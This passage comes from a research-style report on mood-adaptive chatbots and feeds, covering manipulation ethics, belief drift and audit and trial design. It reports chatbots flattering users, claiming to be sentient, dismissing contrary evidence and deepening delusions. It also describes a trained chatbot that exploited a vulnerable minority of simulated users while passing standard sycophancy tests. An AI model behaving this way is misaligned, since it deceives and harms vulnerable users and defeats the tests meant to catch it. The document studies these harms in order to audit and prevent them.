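They then drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot dismissing contrary evidence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked every message against these codes. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages, and claims or suggestions that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

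Six codes covered sycophancy. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages in one passage, but gives the figure as more than 70 per cent in another. Both figures include messages that only summarised what the user had said, which isn't flattery in itself. A narrower code covered messages that gave the user or the conversation grand significance, for example by calling an idea worth billions. These made up 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages.

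People checked 280 randomly chosen messages, each for one code, and found a match in 25. The language model used for the automatic coding marked a match in 49, which suggests that some of the percentages are too high. The pooled figures also depend heavily on a few people, since one participant supplied 31 per cent of all messages and two supplied nearly half.

The logs show how a chatbot can weaken the protection that other sources usually offer. One user presented articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted the chatbot's claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. In another case, according to the researchers' summary, a user had an emotional breakdown and the chatbot responded sycophantically. This is the closest example to mood adaptation in the published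 summaries. The researchers did not code users' moods in each message, so their study can't show whether flattery generally increased when people were upset.

One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. Others were deluded for weeks, which badly damaged their relationships and careers.

### What selected cases can show

These cases show that delusions can develop or deepen during long conversations with a widely used chatbot, and that the chatbot sometimes encourages them. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many users the 19 people represent. People who had equally long conversations without harm had no reason to send in their logs.

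For the same reason, the logs don't establish that flattery caused the delusions. If chatbots flatter users without delusions just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people were harmed, though it might still be dangerous for people who are already vulnerable. Some users may also have had the delusion before the conversation and drawn the chatbot into it. Logs from similar users who weren't harmed would help separate these possibilities.

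Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations that had not been selected for harm, which allows a better estimate of frequency. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This is a share of conversations, so it does not show how many people are affected. If everyone had 500 conversations a year and exactly one in a thousand carried such a risk, one user in a thousand could face it in every conversation, or as many as half of all users could face it once a year.

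The logs are compatible with the trials, in which stored information had weak effects. Five of the 19 participants submitted only one conversation each, and these conversations ranged from 125 to 1,302 messages. In a conversation that long, a chatbot can respond to everything the person has said in it without a profile or any record of earlier conversations. The trials varied the information the chatbot had at the start of a session, but the harm in these cases may have depended more on what happened during the session.

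The amount of use also differed greatly. The participant with the largest log exchanged an average of 208 messages a day with chatbots over 583 days, while people in Talk2AI exchanged 20 a week. A trial of light use can't rule out harm from use as heavy as that participant's.

### Could averages hide a vulnerable minority?

A small average effect can mean that everyone changed a little or that a few people changed a lot. If a month with a chatbot moved one user in a hundred by 30 points on a 100-point belief scale and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be 0.3 points. If unrelated events caused the same 15-point spread as in the drift example, researchers would need around 40,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, one of the largest so far, had 2,028 people in total.

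Counting the people with large changes would not help much in an ordinary trial. In a group of 1,000, unrelated events alone would move about 91 people up by at least 20 points. In the chatbot group, the number would be about 98, and that difference is too small to tell from chance.

Collecting more ratings from each person would help far more. If researchers averaged nine ratings before the month and nine after it, the standard deviation of the unrelated fluctuations would shrink from 15 points to 5, assuming the fluctuations were independent. Almost nobody in the comparison group would then move up by 20 points, while nearly all of the ten affected people in the chatbot group would. Researchers could find this minority with 1,000 people per group if the affected people stayed in the trial.

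Participants might drop out of long studies. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, only 770 met all the requirements for the final dataset. Shi and colleagues analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in their 28-day trial. Someone in a crisis may be especially likely to stop answering surveys, and researchers who monitor participants' welfare, as Kirk and colleagues did, may prevent some of the harm they want to study.

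Some evidence suggests that people differ in how strongly chatbots affect them. Carrillo and colleagues found larger self-reported changes of opinion among people who trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or enjoyed demanding thinking. *Talk2AI*'s measures of people, topics and conversations explained 17 per cent of the variation in these reports, which rose to 55 per cent after allowing for other stable differences between participants. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that, in the month-long trial with OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more socially drawn to it, became more dependent on it.

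The title of Carrillo and colleagues' paper, which says that language models can persuade "only" susceptible people, goes further than their data. Agreeable people may be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation changed their mind, even if it didn't. Some of the stable differences may also come from how people use a rating scale. To show that trusting people are more vulnerable, a trial would have to compare a chatbot group with a comparison group and find that the difference was larger among trusting people than among others.

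Training could also teach a chatbot to exploit only a vulnerable minority of users, as it did with simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The average results from a trial of such a chatbot could still look reassuring.

Only the companies have enough users to study the rarest harms. If signs of a delusional spiral appeared each month in 10 of every 100,000 users with one version of a chatbot and in 15 with another, a trial would need nearly 800,000 users per version to detect the difference reliably. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Companies could also randomly give some users a less flattering version and compare the rates of such cases. To learn whether adapting to mood matters, they would also need a version that was as agreeable as the usual one but did not become more agreeable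 when the user was upset.

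## When is mood-based influence manipulation, and when is it help?

Even a perfect trial of mood adaptation could show only that it changes beliefs, not whether it wrongs anyone. Therapists also choose when to challenge a client's beliefs. Judging whether a system manipulates or helps people therefore requires a moral standard as well as evidence for the four claims.

Two systems might respond to the mood of the person who lost a job. The first is a support tool. On bad evenings the user tells it, "I'm useless and nobody will hire me again." It listens, and questions the belief only once the user seems calm. The second is a video feed that shows clips about a rigged economy when the user seems low, because people in a low mood watch more of them. Both systems estimate mood, wait for a favourable moment and deliver something that may change what the user believes. Most people would probably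 welcome the tool and object to the feed, but it is hard to say why.

### Incentives and intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. To look for an incentive to influence people, researchers can draw a causal diagram and check whether any path from the system's actions to its reward passes through the user's state of mind.

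The feed has an incentive to make users more aggrieved, since aggrieved users watch more clips. But the support tool also has an incentive to change users' opinions of themselves if its developers reward it for improving those opinions. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar case, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises and would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe.

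Whether the reward depends on the user's own aims seems more important. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, accepts influence that serves the user's goals, is transparent and leaves room to refuse. It objects when the designer's objectives displace the user's interests. The support tool could also fail this test if its maker earns money from daily use, because the maker loses income when a user recovers and cancels the subscription.

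As Carroll and colleagues use the word, a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. It doesn't have to be conscious. This definition excludes accidents, such as a feed showing someone a grievance clip on a bad evening while testing content at random. One possible check is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Both systems could meet this condition, because the feed might drop the clips if users in a low mood stopped watching them, and the tool might stop waiting if waiting no longer helped.

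Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps those that increase engagement. Nobody chose the resulting influence, but we might well call it manipulation if a person had chosen it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence, a definition that suits such systems better. In a later version of this view, the manipulator disregards whether a method gives people reasons for what they come to think or do. The feed is careless in this sense because it selects clips for watch time, whether or not they give the user good reason to think the economy is rigged. A well-designed support tool would select evidence that bears on the user's belief, but it could be as careless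 as the feed if developers rewarded it only for cheering people up.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. If we know that someone is trying to persuade us, we can take that into account. Even people acting under threat know why they are acting, but people who have been manipulated don't fully understand why they made their decision.

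One of their examples is the 2017 report about Facebook and teenagers' moods. They argue that timing ads to moments when teenagers feel vulnerable would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", because few teenagers would know why they were seeing that ad just then. The feed with the grievance clips fails the test for the same reason.

The support tool may fail it too. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that drinking that evening would be a bad idea. Friends secretly arrange for the person to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation, even though the person would agree that the decision was good. A tool that waits for a calm moment without telling the user does much the same thing as these friends.

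The tool could avoid this problem by telling the user at the start that it will wait until they are calmer before disagreeing with their harsh thoughts. It wouldn't have to explain all the psychology, just as smokers can understand why a cigarette packet carries a graphic warning without knowing exactly how the warning affects them. But a general notice may not be enough for a system that keeps adapting, as one participant in the heart-rate experiment found.

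Klenk objects that manipulation can be open, as with a guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has either had no real choice, which is coercion, or has acted on a bad reason. But by their definition, the feed would no longer be manipulative if it labelled each grievance clip "chosen because you seem down" and users understood the label, even though it might do just as much damage. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define manipulation, treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading indicator, which seems a reasonable compromise.

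### Does the influence bypass reason?

Another possible difference is that the tool helps the user think, while the feed gets in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If manipulation must literally bypass reason, only influences such as hypnosis count, and nagging and flattery do not. A definition that covers every non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview.

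The philosopher Robert Noggle suggested a more workable version, in which beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Manipulation is then an attempt to make someone fall short of these standards. The feed would do something similar, though not deliberately, if it kept the user's attention on grievances that had little to do with finding work. The tool, by contrast, is meant to bring an exaggerated belief closer to the truth.

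However, in Garrett and colleagues' experiment, only the unthreatened group gave bad news less weight than good. A tool that waits until the user is calm may therefore reach them when they give bad news the least weight, rather than when their judgement is most accurate, which makes its timing harder to defend.

There may still be good reasons to wait, for instance if the user can't bear to argue about the belief on a bad evening. But the tool should then offer evidence that the user can return to in any mood, because an argument that convinces the user only on good days depends on mood as much as the feed's clips do.

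### Harm

By one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off overall without it. The feed causes harm if its clips persuade the user to stop applying for jobs. But a clip might be accurate and prompt the user to challenge an unfair dismissal. The tool could do harm by talking someone out of a harsh but correct belief, such as that their drinking is out of control. Whether there was harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to determine in an audit.

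Harm can't define manipulation either, because manipulation sometimes benefits people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) therefore asks separately whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong. An example from the encyclopedia shows why both questions are useful. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help. By this reasoning, designing a support tool to secretly wait until the user is calm needs a justification even if the user benefits, and it is hard to think of one if telling the user would work just as well.

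### Which self should judge?

Perhaps the user should decide whether a change was welcome, but the change may also affect the user's answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a system's actions can alter a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions.

In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing, which he always rates at 0. Bob dislikes the content at first and rates it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his original outlook. If the system shows him the content once a day for ten days, whether this was good for him depends on whether we use his original ratings or his ratings as a conspiracy theorist.

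| Who judges | Total over ten days | Weakness of this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + (9 × 100) = +800 | Rewards the system for converting him |
| Bob at the end | 10 × 100 = +1,000 | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Can lock in whatever outlook he starts with |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Gives up on helping him improve beyond that |
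| An idealised Bob | Depends on the ideal | Someone has to decide what the ideal Bob wants |

Judging by Bob's original preferences is reassuring only because he starts out disliking conspiracy content. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would require the system to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changed his mind.

The support tool could run into this problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought while a therapy chatbot is learning his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging those thoughts, even if Charlie would have come to question them. A user who feels useless might likewise prefer a tool that agrees. Asking the user after recovery would favour the helpful tool, but the same rule would also favour the feed, because a user it has converted may be just as grateful.

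Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which the system may influence someone only if every version of the person that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as doing nothing:

*EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ*

Here *θ* is a possible cognitive state, *π* is the system's policy, *π₀* is the policy of doing nothing, and *EU_θ* is the expected total rating from a person in state *θ*. In Bob's case the rule allows only inaction, because the two Bobs disagree. It could also forbid the support tool from questioning a harsh belief if the user wants only agreement when their mood is low. All eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compared either permitted undesirable influence or were too cautious.

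They add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system encourages a child to practise the piano, which the child hates at first and later loves. The ratings could be identical to Bob's, but many parents would approve. The support tool and the feed could also produce identical ratings, so we can't tell them apart by satisfaction alone.

### Asking people what they want to become

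In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest finding out how people want their preferences to change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that prevented every change of taste would keep such people from changing in ways they want.

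Ashton and Franklin propose that a system ask for consent before it shows something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. The person who lost a job might answer, "I want to follow the news without becoming bitter." That answer would count against the feed's clips and perhaps in favour of the tool.

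Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the objection that a system could change the meta-preferences first and then obtain genuine consent. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. Companies may also be reluctant to act on the answers, since a user who wants to spend less time on a service costs them money.

Moods create a further difficulty because people may want different things on good and bad evenings. In another example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she wants fast food and tells it to forget the earlier instruction. It is unclear which request the assistant should respect. Similarly, the user might ask at noon for no economy clips after ten at night, then demand them at eleven. A system that can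 choose when to ask for consent can therefore influence the answer. Asking users when they are in different moods would help, as would letting them see and change what they agreed to earlier.

### Beliefs and the standard of truth

Beliefs are easier to judge than preferences in one respect, because they can be true or false. Whether a conspiracy exists doesn't depend on what Bob believes. Carroll and colleagues' model combines beliefs and preferences in a single state, so it gives the converted Bob's ratings the same standing as the original Bob's. But if he enjoys the content because he now believes false claims, we have a reason to discount his enthusiasm that we wouldn't have if he had come to like jazz.

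Employment figures can disprove the claim that no one over fifty ever gets hired again. If a system brings a user's estimate of how often it happens closer to those figures, the user's belief has improved, even if the user would have preferred agreement at the time.

Truth is a less decisive test when a belief includes a value judgement. Figures can show that many people find work after losing a job, but they can't show how much a job should matter to someone's sense of worth, and the belief "I'm useless" is partly about that. Accurate statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example of someone who tells you about recent crashes to keep you off a plane.

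A true belief can also come from an objectionable method, as it did for the martini drinker. We can check whether a user's beliefs have become more accurate, but the user may still reasonably object to how the system changed them.

### The case for responding to mood

Mood-blind systems can also do harm, because ignoring someone's distress is a choice too. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as withholding useful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home. A chatbot would fail in a similar way if it answered "nobody will hire me again" with the list of job sites it gives everyone.

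A feed can't avoid influencing people either, because it has to show something first, but that doesn't excuse every choice of what to show. The encyclopedia compares a similar defence of influence to a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers should make AI systems serve human goals while accounting for how a system and its user change each other over time. They call this socioaffective alignment. It matters most when people feel they have a relationship with the system, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to.

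Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for a system's use of social and emotional cues to obtain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. For example, a chatbot might learn to agree more with unhappy users because they then rate it more highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites multiple studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

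Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companions can relieve loneliness and may help some users who are thinking about suicide. They want systems to support people's needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others, but these needs can conflict with what a user wants at the moment. For example, honest disagreement might help a user more over the next year, even though reassurance may feel better tonight. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if the user is looking for that kind of help, a system could use evidence and sound arguments to encourage change, even if this causes some short-term discomfort.

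This supports the tool's approach, provided the user has agreed to it. The tool can comfort the user right away and disagree later, without endorsing the harsh belief in the meantime. Kelley and Riedl's results on personal advice suggest that a chatbot can be more comforting without agreeing more.

But the tool shouldn't wait for calm in an emergency. If a user goes from saying "I'm useless" to saying "everyone would be better off without me", the tool should respond to the danger at once, even if the user had asked it to save difficult conversations for a better day.

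## How can slow changes in belief be audited?

To find out whether a system is changing its users' beliefs, an auditor needs something to compare those beliefs with, such as the same users' earlier beliefs or the beliefs of similar people using a version that ignores mood. Most safety tests of chatbots make no such comparison. Testers send a model a set of prompts and grade each reply by itself.

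### Why tests of single replies miss drift

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether people over fifty still find work. The assistant can truthfully start with how long the search usually takes, which is discouraging, or with how many people succeed. Suppose it starts with the discouraging fact 45 per cent of the time when the user sounds neutral and 55 per cent of the time when the user sounds sad. A grader who reads the replies one by one will pass them all, because each is accurate and polite. An auditor can find the difference only by comparing the two percentages, and needs about 390 replies in each mood for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

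The effect of one reply on a person is even harder to detect. In the drift example, the feed moved a belief by 0.2 points on an evening when it exploited a low mood, while unrelated events changed people's answers by about 15 points. Researchers would need about 88,000 people per group to detect that 0.2-point shift. After 90 days with feedback *g* at 0.04, the drift would reach 3.6 points, and about 280 people per group would be enough to detect it.

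Test prompts also usually lack a real user's history. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2 per cent of its simulated users still did well on standard sycophancy tests, probably because nothing in those tests marked a user as exploitable.

### Replaying a request in a different mood

An easy improvement is to replay the same request with only the mood changed. The auditor saves a request and all the information the system had at that moment, including its memory of the user. The auditor then changes the signs of mood, for example by adding a sentence about feeling hopeless or slowing the recorded scrolling speed. Chatbots answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor must collect many replies for each mood. Ibrahim and colleagues did much the same when they added expressions of sadness to factual questions.

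A reply can differ with the user's mood for good reasons. A sad user may want gentler wording, and a mention of hopelessness may justify asking whether the person is safe. The auditor should therefore score tone and substance separately, for instance by listing the important facts in the neutral reply and checking whether the reply to the sad user includes them.

Replay can show that a system adapts to mood and in which direction, but not that this changes anyone's beliefs. It also misses any signal the auditor didn't think to vary. If the system adapts by choosing when to send a notification, the auditor has to replay that decision too. Outsiders can run these tests on a chatbot, but usually only the company can edit the signals that reach a feed's recommender.

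### Simulated users over many sessions

An auditor can look for patterns over time by having a program simulate a user with good and bad days for ninety sessions, once with the mood-adaptive system and once with a copy that ignores mood. Comparing the two could reveal a strategy that isn't visible in any single session, like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans found in their simulated recommender. But the test measures only the system's behavior, not its effect on real users' beliefs, because the researchers decide how easily the simulated user's beliefs change.

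*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) uses scripted users to test how well language models follow changing opinions. Each of its 2,400 scripts covers 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. In some sessions the user learns something new and changes their mind. In others the user contradicts an earlier statement, or talks without receiving any new evidence. The tested model estimates the user's beliefs on scales from −1 to 1, and the researchers compare its estimates with those of human annotators.

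One of their measures, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model clearly changes its estimate, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. They tested seven models from 2024. When the models could look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on this index, at +0.63 against +0.42 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was better at following justified changes of mind, scoring 0.83 out of 1 against Claude's 0.74.

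These scores don't measure influence on users, because the scripts fix the user's beliefs in advance and nothing the model says can change them. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models mirroring and reinforcing their users is "already happening in current production models", but their design can't show this.

Their measure of drift, the Drift Coherence Score, is also flawed. In sessions without new evidence, it compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the annotated beliefs moved, and subtracts the agreement from 1. The published formula gives any model a perfect score if the annotated beliefs stay exactly the same, but a model loses points for correctly following slight changes in them.

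### Drift in a model is not drift in a user

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied how models stray from their instructions during a conversation. At each turn, they compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with GPT-4.1's. In one test, a model had to write exactly three formal bullet points while the user pressed it for eight turns to be more casual. In another, models played customers who were shopping or booking flights.

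Dongre and colleagues found that the gap between each model and GPT-4.1 levelled off over time, and that reminders of the original goal made it smaller. For one model, reminders lowered the estimated final gap from 20.4 to 17.6 on their measure. They describe this with an equation much like the one for belief drift, in which a pull back towards the starting point limits how large the gap can become.

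A chatbot's behavior and a user's beliefs can still drift separately. If a chatbot flatters someone in the same way every evening, its behavior hasn't drifted, but the user's beliefs may be moving steadily. A chatbot that stops using bullet points has drifted, probably without affecting what anyone believes. The measure also depends on the reference model, so a model that copied GPT-4.1's flattery exactly would show no drift.

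In the test with customers, models playing users strayed from their characters, so a simulated user in an audit may do the same. Before attributing a change in a simulated user to a system, an auditor should check whether the same change happens without the system.

### Estimating a shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. The method requires only records of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose.

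1. The researchers assume a rule that links preferences to choices, under which people choose an item more often the more they like it.
2. They train a model to infer each person's next preferences from the history so far. They can't observe the preferences, so they check whether the inferred ones predict the person's actual next choice.
3. They let the new recommender pick items for a simulated person, use the model to predict the choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.
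4. They average many such runs to forecast how preferences would change across users.

Some users have already changed under the old recommender, so a forecast that starts from today would miss part of the effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore also describe how to infer a person's earliest preferences from later choices and start the simulation from those.

They then measure how far the forecast is from a change they consider safe. For each item the person chooses, they calculate its value under the preferences the recommender has produced, and subtract its value under the safe preferences:

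*D = Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)*

Here *xₜ* is the item chosen at step *t*, *uₜ* represents the person's preferences at that step, and their dot product is the item's value to someone with those preferences. *D* is large when people like what they are getting only because the system has changed them.

Carroll and colleagues tried two versions of the safe preferences. The first was the person's initial preferences. The second was the preferences the person would have developed with a recommender that showed random items, which the researchers treat as an approximation to having no recommender. To penalise shifts during training, they rewarded the recommender for the value of its items under both versions and under the person's current preferences, giving all three equal weight.

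They tested the method on simulated users. The table shows engagement over ten steps and the two distances, which are differences between their published scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | *D* from starting preferences | *D* from random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

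The penalty removed most of the shift but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent. The negative value means the chosen items suited people's starting preferences better than their current ones.

These figures rely on perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no auditor of a real system would have. When Carroll and colleagues used the model they had learned from past choices, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's distance from starting preferences at 4.30 instead of 7.57, and its distance from random-recommender preferences at 3.53 instead of 8.58. An auditor could use such a model to compare two recommenders, but not to certify that a shift is below some limit.

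The researchers also designed the simulation so that changing people would improve the recommender's results. They expect real preferences to depend partly on beliefs about the world, and modeling that would take much more data. To apply the method to mood, an auditor would forecast the same recommender's effects with and without its mood signals. Past data could support such a forecast only if it included people's moods and some measure of their beliefs.

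### Change compared with what?

The choice of baseline can matter more than the method. Suppose the person who lost a job puts the chance that the economy is rigged at 50 per cent in January and at 65 per cent in April, after three months with a mood-adaptive feed. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Belief in April under the baseline | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| The person's belief in January | 50% | 15 points |
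| No feed | 58% | 7 points |
| Chronological feed | 60% | 5 points |
| Mood-blind feed | 64% | 1 point |

Measuring change from the January baseline attributes all of it to the feed, including changes caused by real economic news. It would also give a perfect score to a system that stopped people from ever changing their minds. Researchers can't observe the other three beliefs in a person who used the mood-adaptive feed, so they have to estimate them from groups of similar people.

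Only the mood-blind baseline isolates the effect of mood adaptation, but comparing against it leaves out the effect of the rest of the feed. In this example, an audit of mood adaptation would find 1 point and miss the 6 points that the mood-blind feed adds compared with no feed. An auditor should therefore report results against at least two baselines.

A random recommender is also an imperfect stand-in for having no feed, because random content influences people too. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the random recommender moved preferences in the opposite direction from the long-horizon recommender, so the long-horizon recommender looks worse compared with the random one than with people's starting preferences.

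### Experiments and records from real users

The most direct method is a long-term comparison group. A company randomly gives a small share of its users a version that ignores mood for six months and regularly asks both groups what they believe. This covers phones as well as computers and measures changes in belief directly. It misses beliefs that nobody asks about and effects that spread from one group to the other through shared posts. Clicks can't replace the surveys, since a person's beliefs can change while their clicks stay the same.

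The company should include new users, because existing ones may already have changed, as the trial on X suggests.

Outside researchers can run experiments with a browser extension. Piccardi and colleagues did this in a ten-day trial on X, and their *Science* paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, stresses that the method needs no cooperation from the platform. Stray and colleagues used an extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items each platform delivered and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw anything.

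An extension could weaken the link between mood and content by holding back some of a day's posts and showing them on a randomly chosen later day. Nobody has tried this, and it would work badly for breaking news. The extension also couldn't stop the platform's own algorithm from responding to mood, because it receives only the posts that the algorithm has already chosen. Extensions miss most phone use too, although the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team has an early Android version of its software.

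Users can also download records of what they watched or wrote and donate them to researchers, who compare them with repeated surveys of mood and belief. Some of Moore and colleagues' chat logs came from such donations. With enough records, researchers could check whether a person's feed differs on evenings when they feel low and whether a change in belief follows.

Donated records can't show what caused a change in belief. A bad week at work could lower someone's mood, alter what they click on and make them more pessimistic, even if the feed had no influence. The records may also list only what a person opened, not what else the system offered. They are most useful for deciding which topics and users a randomised trial should focus on.

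### The missing trial

A trial that isolates mood adaptation would need three groups. For the first month, everyone would use the mood-blind version while the system recorded its mood estimates without acting on them. The trial would then run for six months.

| Arm | What the system uses to choose content |
|---|---|
| Mood-adaptive | The user's estimated mood at that moment |
| Mood-blind | The user's usual mood only |
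| Shuffled | An estimate of the same user's mood at the same hour on a random earlier day |

The shuffled arm separates timing from content. Suppose the mood-adaptive feed shows the rigged-economy clips on bad evenings and the mood-blind feed rarely shows them. Beliefs in these two arms could differ because one group saw more clips. Users in the shuffled arm would see roughly as many clips as the mood-adaptive group, but not timed to their bad evenings. If their beliefs changed just as much, the timing would not matter, although mood adaptation would still have changed what people saw. The researchers would have to count the clips in each arm, because people's reactions also affect what the feed shows next.

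Chatbots are harder to test this way because the user's words reveal their mood. A second model could restate each message in neutral language in all three arms and attach the mood estimate assigned to that arm. The conversation would feel less natural, but equally so in every arm. Messages that suggest danger should reach the chatbot unedited.

The surveys should include beliefs that researchers can check against facts, such as estimates of the share of people over fifty who find work within a year. Each participant should also name a few personal worries at the start, because a feed might affect different beliefs in different people. Survey requests should arrive at random times and include a mood rating, so that researchers don't mistake one gloomy evening for a lasting change. A final survey three months after the trial would show how much of any change remains.

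### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison between two arms, the number of people needed in each is

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²*

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If researchers measure the same belief before the trial, they can account for much of the difference between people. This multiplies the required number by *1 − ρ²*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.36.

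| Effect | People per arm | With a baseline measure (*ρ* = 0.8) | Recruits per arm if 40% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 390 | 980 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 | 15,700 |

Gauthier and colleagues found the larger effect for X's whole algorithm, and the smaller one is close to the result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Mood adaptation is only one part of a feed, so 0.03 SD is the more realistic target, and the true effect could be smaller still. To detect an effect of 0.01 SD, even a trial with the baseline measure would need about 57,000 people per arm to finish, and probably only a company could run a trial that large.

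The correlation of 0.8 is also an assumption. Answers to a single question may correlate at only 0.5 over six months, and the baseline would then reduce the number of people needed by 25 per cent instead of 64. Averaging several questions about the same belief would raise the correlation. The mood-adaptive arm also has to be compared with both of the other arms, and keeping the total risk of a false alarm across these two main comparisons at 5 per cent would take about 21 per cent more people.

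The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that the team had budgeted $20 per participant for recruitment, but social media advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation. The team then turned to market research firms. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, which led to over 15,000 installations but only about 7,000 participants by the time of the update. The cost per participant was $60 to $65, including payments to participants. At that price, recruiting for the three-arm trial would cost less than $200,000 to detect an effect of 0.12 SD and about $3 million to detect one of 0.03 SD, excluding software and staff.

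### Dropout, subgroups and repeated looks

Researchers tend to overestimate how many people will stay. In that trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) expected about 15,000 users at the start and at most 12,000 at the end. According to Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the first survey, 5,700 the second and 3,739 the last. The dropout rate in the table is based on the last figure, which is 40 per cent of the 9,386 people in the main sample.

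Dropout reduces a trial's power, but it does more harm when it depends on the effect being measured. Suppose mood adaptation makes one person in fifty more pessimistic by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged, so the average effect is 0.02 SD. If half of the affected people leave and nobody else does, the average among those who remain is 0.01 SD. The arms would differ in dropout by only one percentage point, which researchers could easily miss. Researchers should therefore pay participants to complete the last survey even if they have stopped using the system. A short weekly question in the feed would also provide a recent answer from anyone who quits.

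To test whether an effect is 0.12 SD larger in one half of the participants than in the other, researchers need about 1,570 people per arm with the baseline measure, four times as many as for an overall effect of 0.12 SD. They should name only a few subgroups in advance, such as heavy users, people whose moods vary a lot and people with few other sources of news, because testing twenty subgroups where no effect exists produces one false alarm on average.

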